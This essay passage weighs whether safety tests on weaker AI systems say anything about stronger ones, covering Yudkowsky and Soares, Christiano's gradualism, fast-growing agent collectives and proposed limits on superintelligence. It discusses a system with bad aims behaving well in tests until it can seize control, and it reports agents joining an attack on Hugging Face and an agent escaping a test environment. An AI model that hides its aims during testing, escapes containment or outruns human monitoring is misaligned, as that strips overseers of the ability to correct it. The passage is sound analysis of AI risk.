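In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that safety results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. They say engineers can experiment and learn from mistakes before AI systems could overpower humanity, but their methods have to work afterward, when a failure could leave nobody to correct it. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

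Suppose a system has behaved well in 10,000 tests, but it could not have gained anything by trying to seize control in any of them. A system with good aims would have behaved well, and so would one with bad aims that understood it was too weak to succeed. Because both were equally likely to pass, the results don't change the odds of which kind of system it is, which is the most important question. The tests can still reveal ordinary faults, such as carelessness with customers' files.

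Gradualists expect abilities to grow in small steps, with feedback at each one. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2018 that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. If so, people would live with very capable AI for some time before anything stronger arrived. In 2022 he agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to succeed on the first attempt that really matters, but disagreed that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures.

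That distinction is the main point in dispute, and Christiano seems right about it. A supervision method that has worked across several generations of models is more trustworthy than one that has worked for only one. But small steps don't remove the risk. If a method has a 95 per cent chance of working on each new generation, it has only a 60 per cent chance of working on ten in a row (0.95¹⁰). The first system able to overpower people also has completely different options from its predecessor, even if it is only slightly more capable.

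Collectives also weaken the gradualist position because they can grow quickly. Training a more capable model takes months, but a company with enough hardware can go from 100 copies to 10,000 in an afternoon. Developers may learn little about the group from testing one copy. OpenAI was testing its agents one at a time when more than 1,000 of them joined in the attack on Hugging Face. Gradualists can cite the same event because it gave developers a warning from systems too weak to do lasting damage.

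Tests of weaker systems tell us more about the abilities of stronger ones than about their safety. If 1,000 agents can prove a theorem, 1,000 better agents probably can too, although o3 achieved less for its group than the weaker o3-mini. Good behaviour by weaker agents gives no similar assurance about stronger ones, because a more capable system has more ways to misbehave and may be better at recognising a test. We could therefore have excellent evidence that a collective is becoming superintelligent but very little evidence about what it would do next.

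### Why developers may never run the decisive trial

The most direct test of the argument is to build the collective and see whether it outperforms the best human groups. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people could permanently lose control to the AI systems by running that test. Even developers who think the two are far too pessimistic may decide that the test isn't worth the risk.

OpenAI's leaders came close to saying so in November 2026, when they proposed their limits on superintelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".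 On this view, alignment alone would not make the trial safe.

Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Developers would therefore approach the decisive trial in stages and might stop before reaching it.

Competition discourages companies from pausing alone, because they would lose ground to their rivals. OpenAI argues that commercial competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. In September, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

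A limit on the ability of individual models could also make groups of models more attractive. Because perplexity doesn't depend on the number of copies, a company could stay below the limit and use its extra computing to run more of them. Monitoring would then get harder even if no model in the group became more capable. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. Someone who read one every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost four years to read them all. If the first threshold depends on whether people can follow what AI systems are doing, it would have to cover the size of a group as well as the ability of its members.
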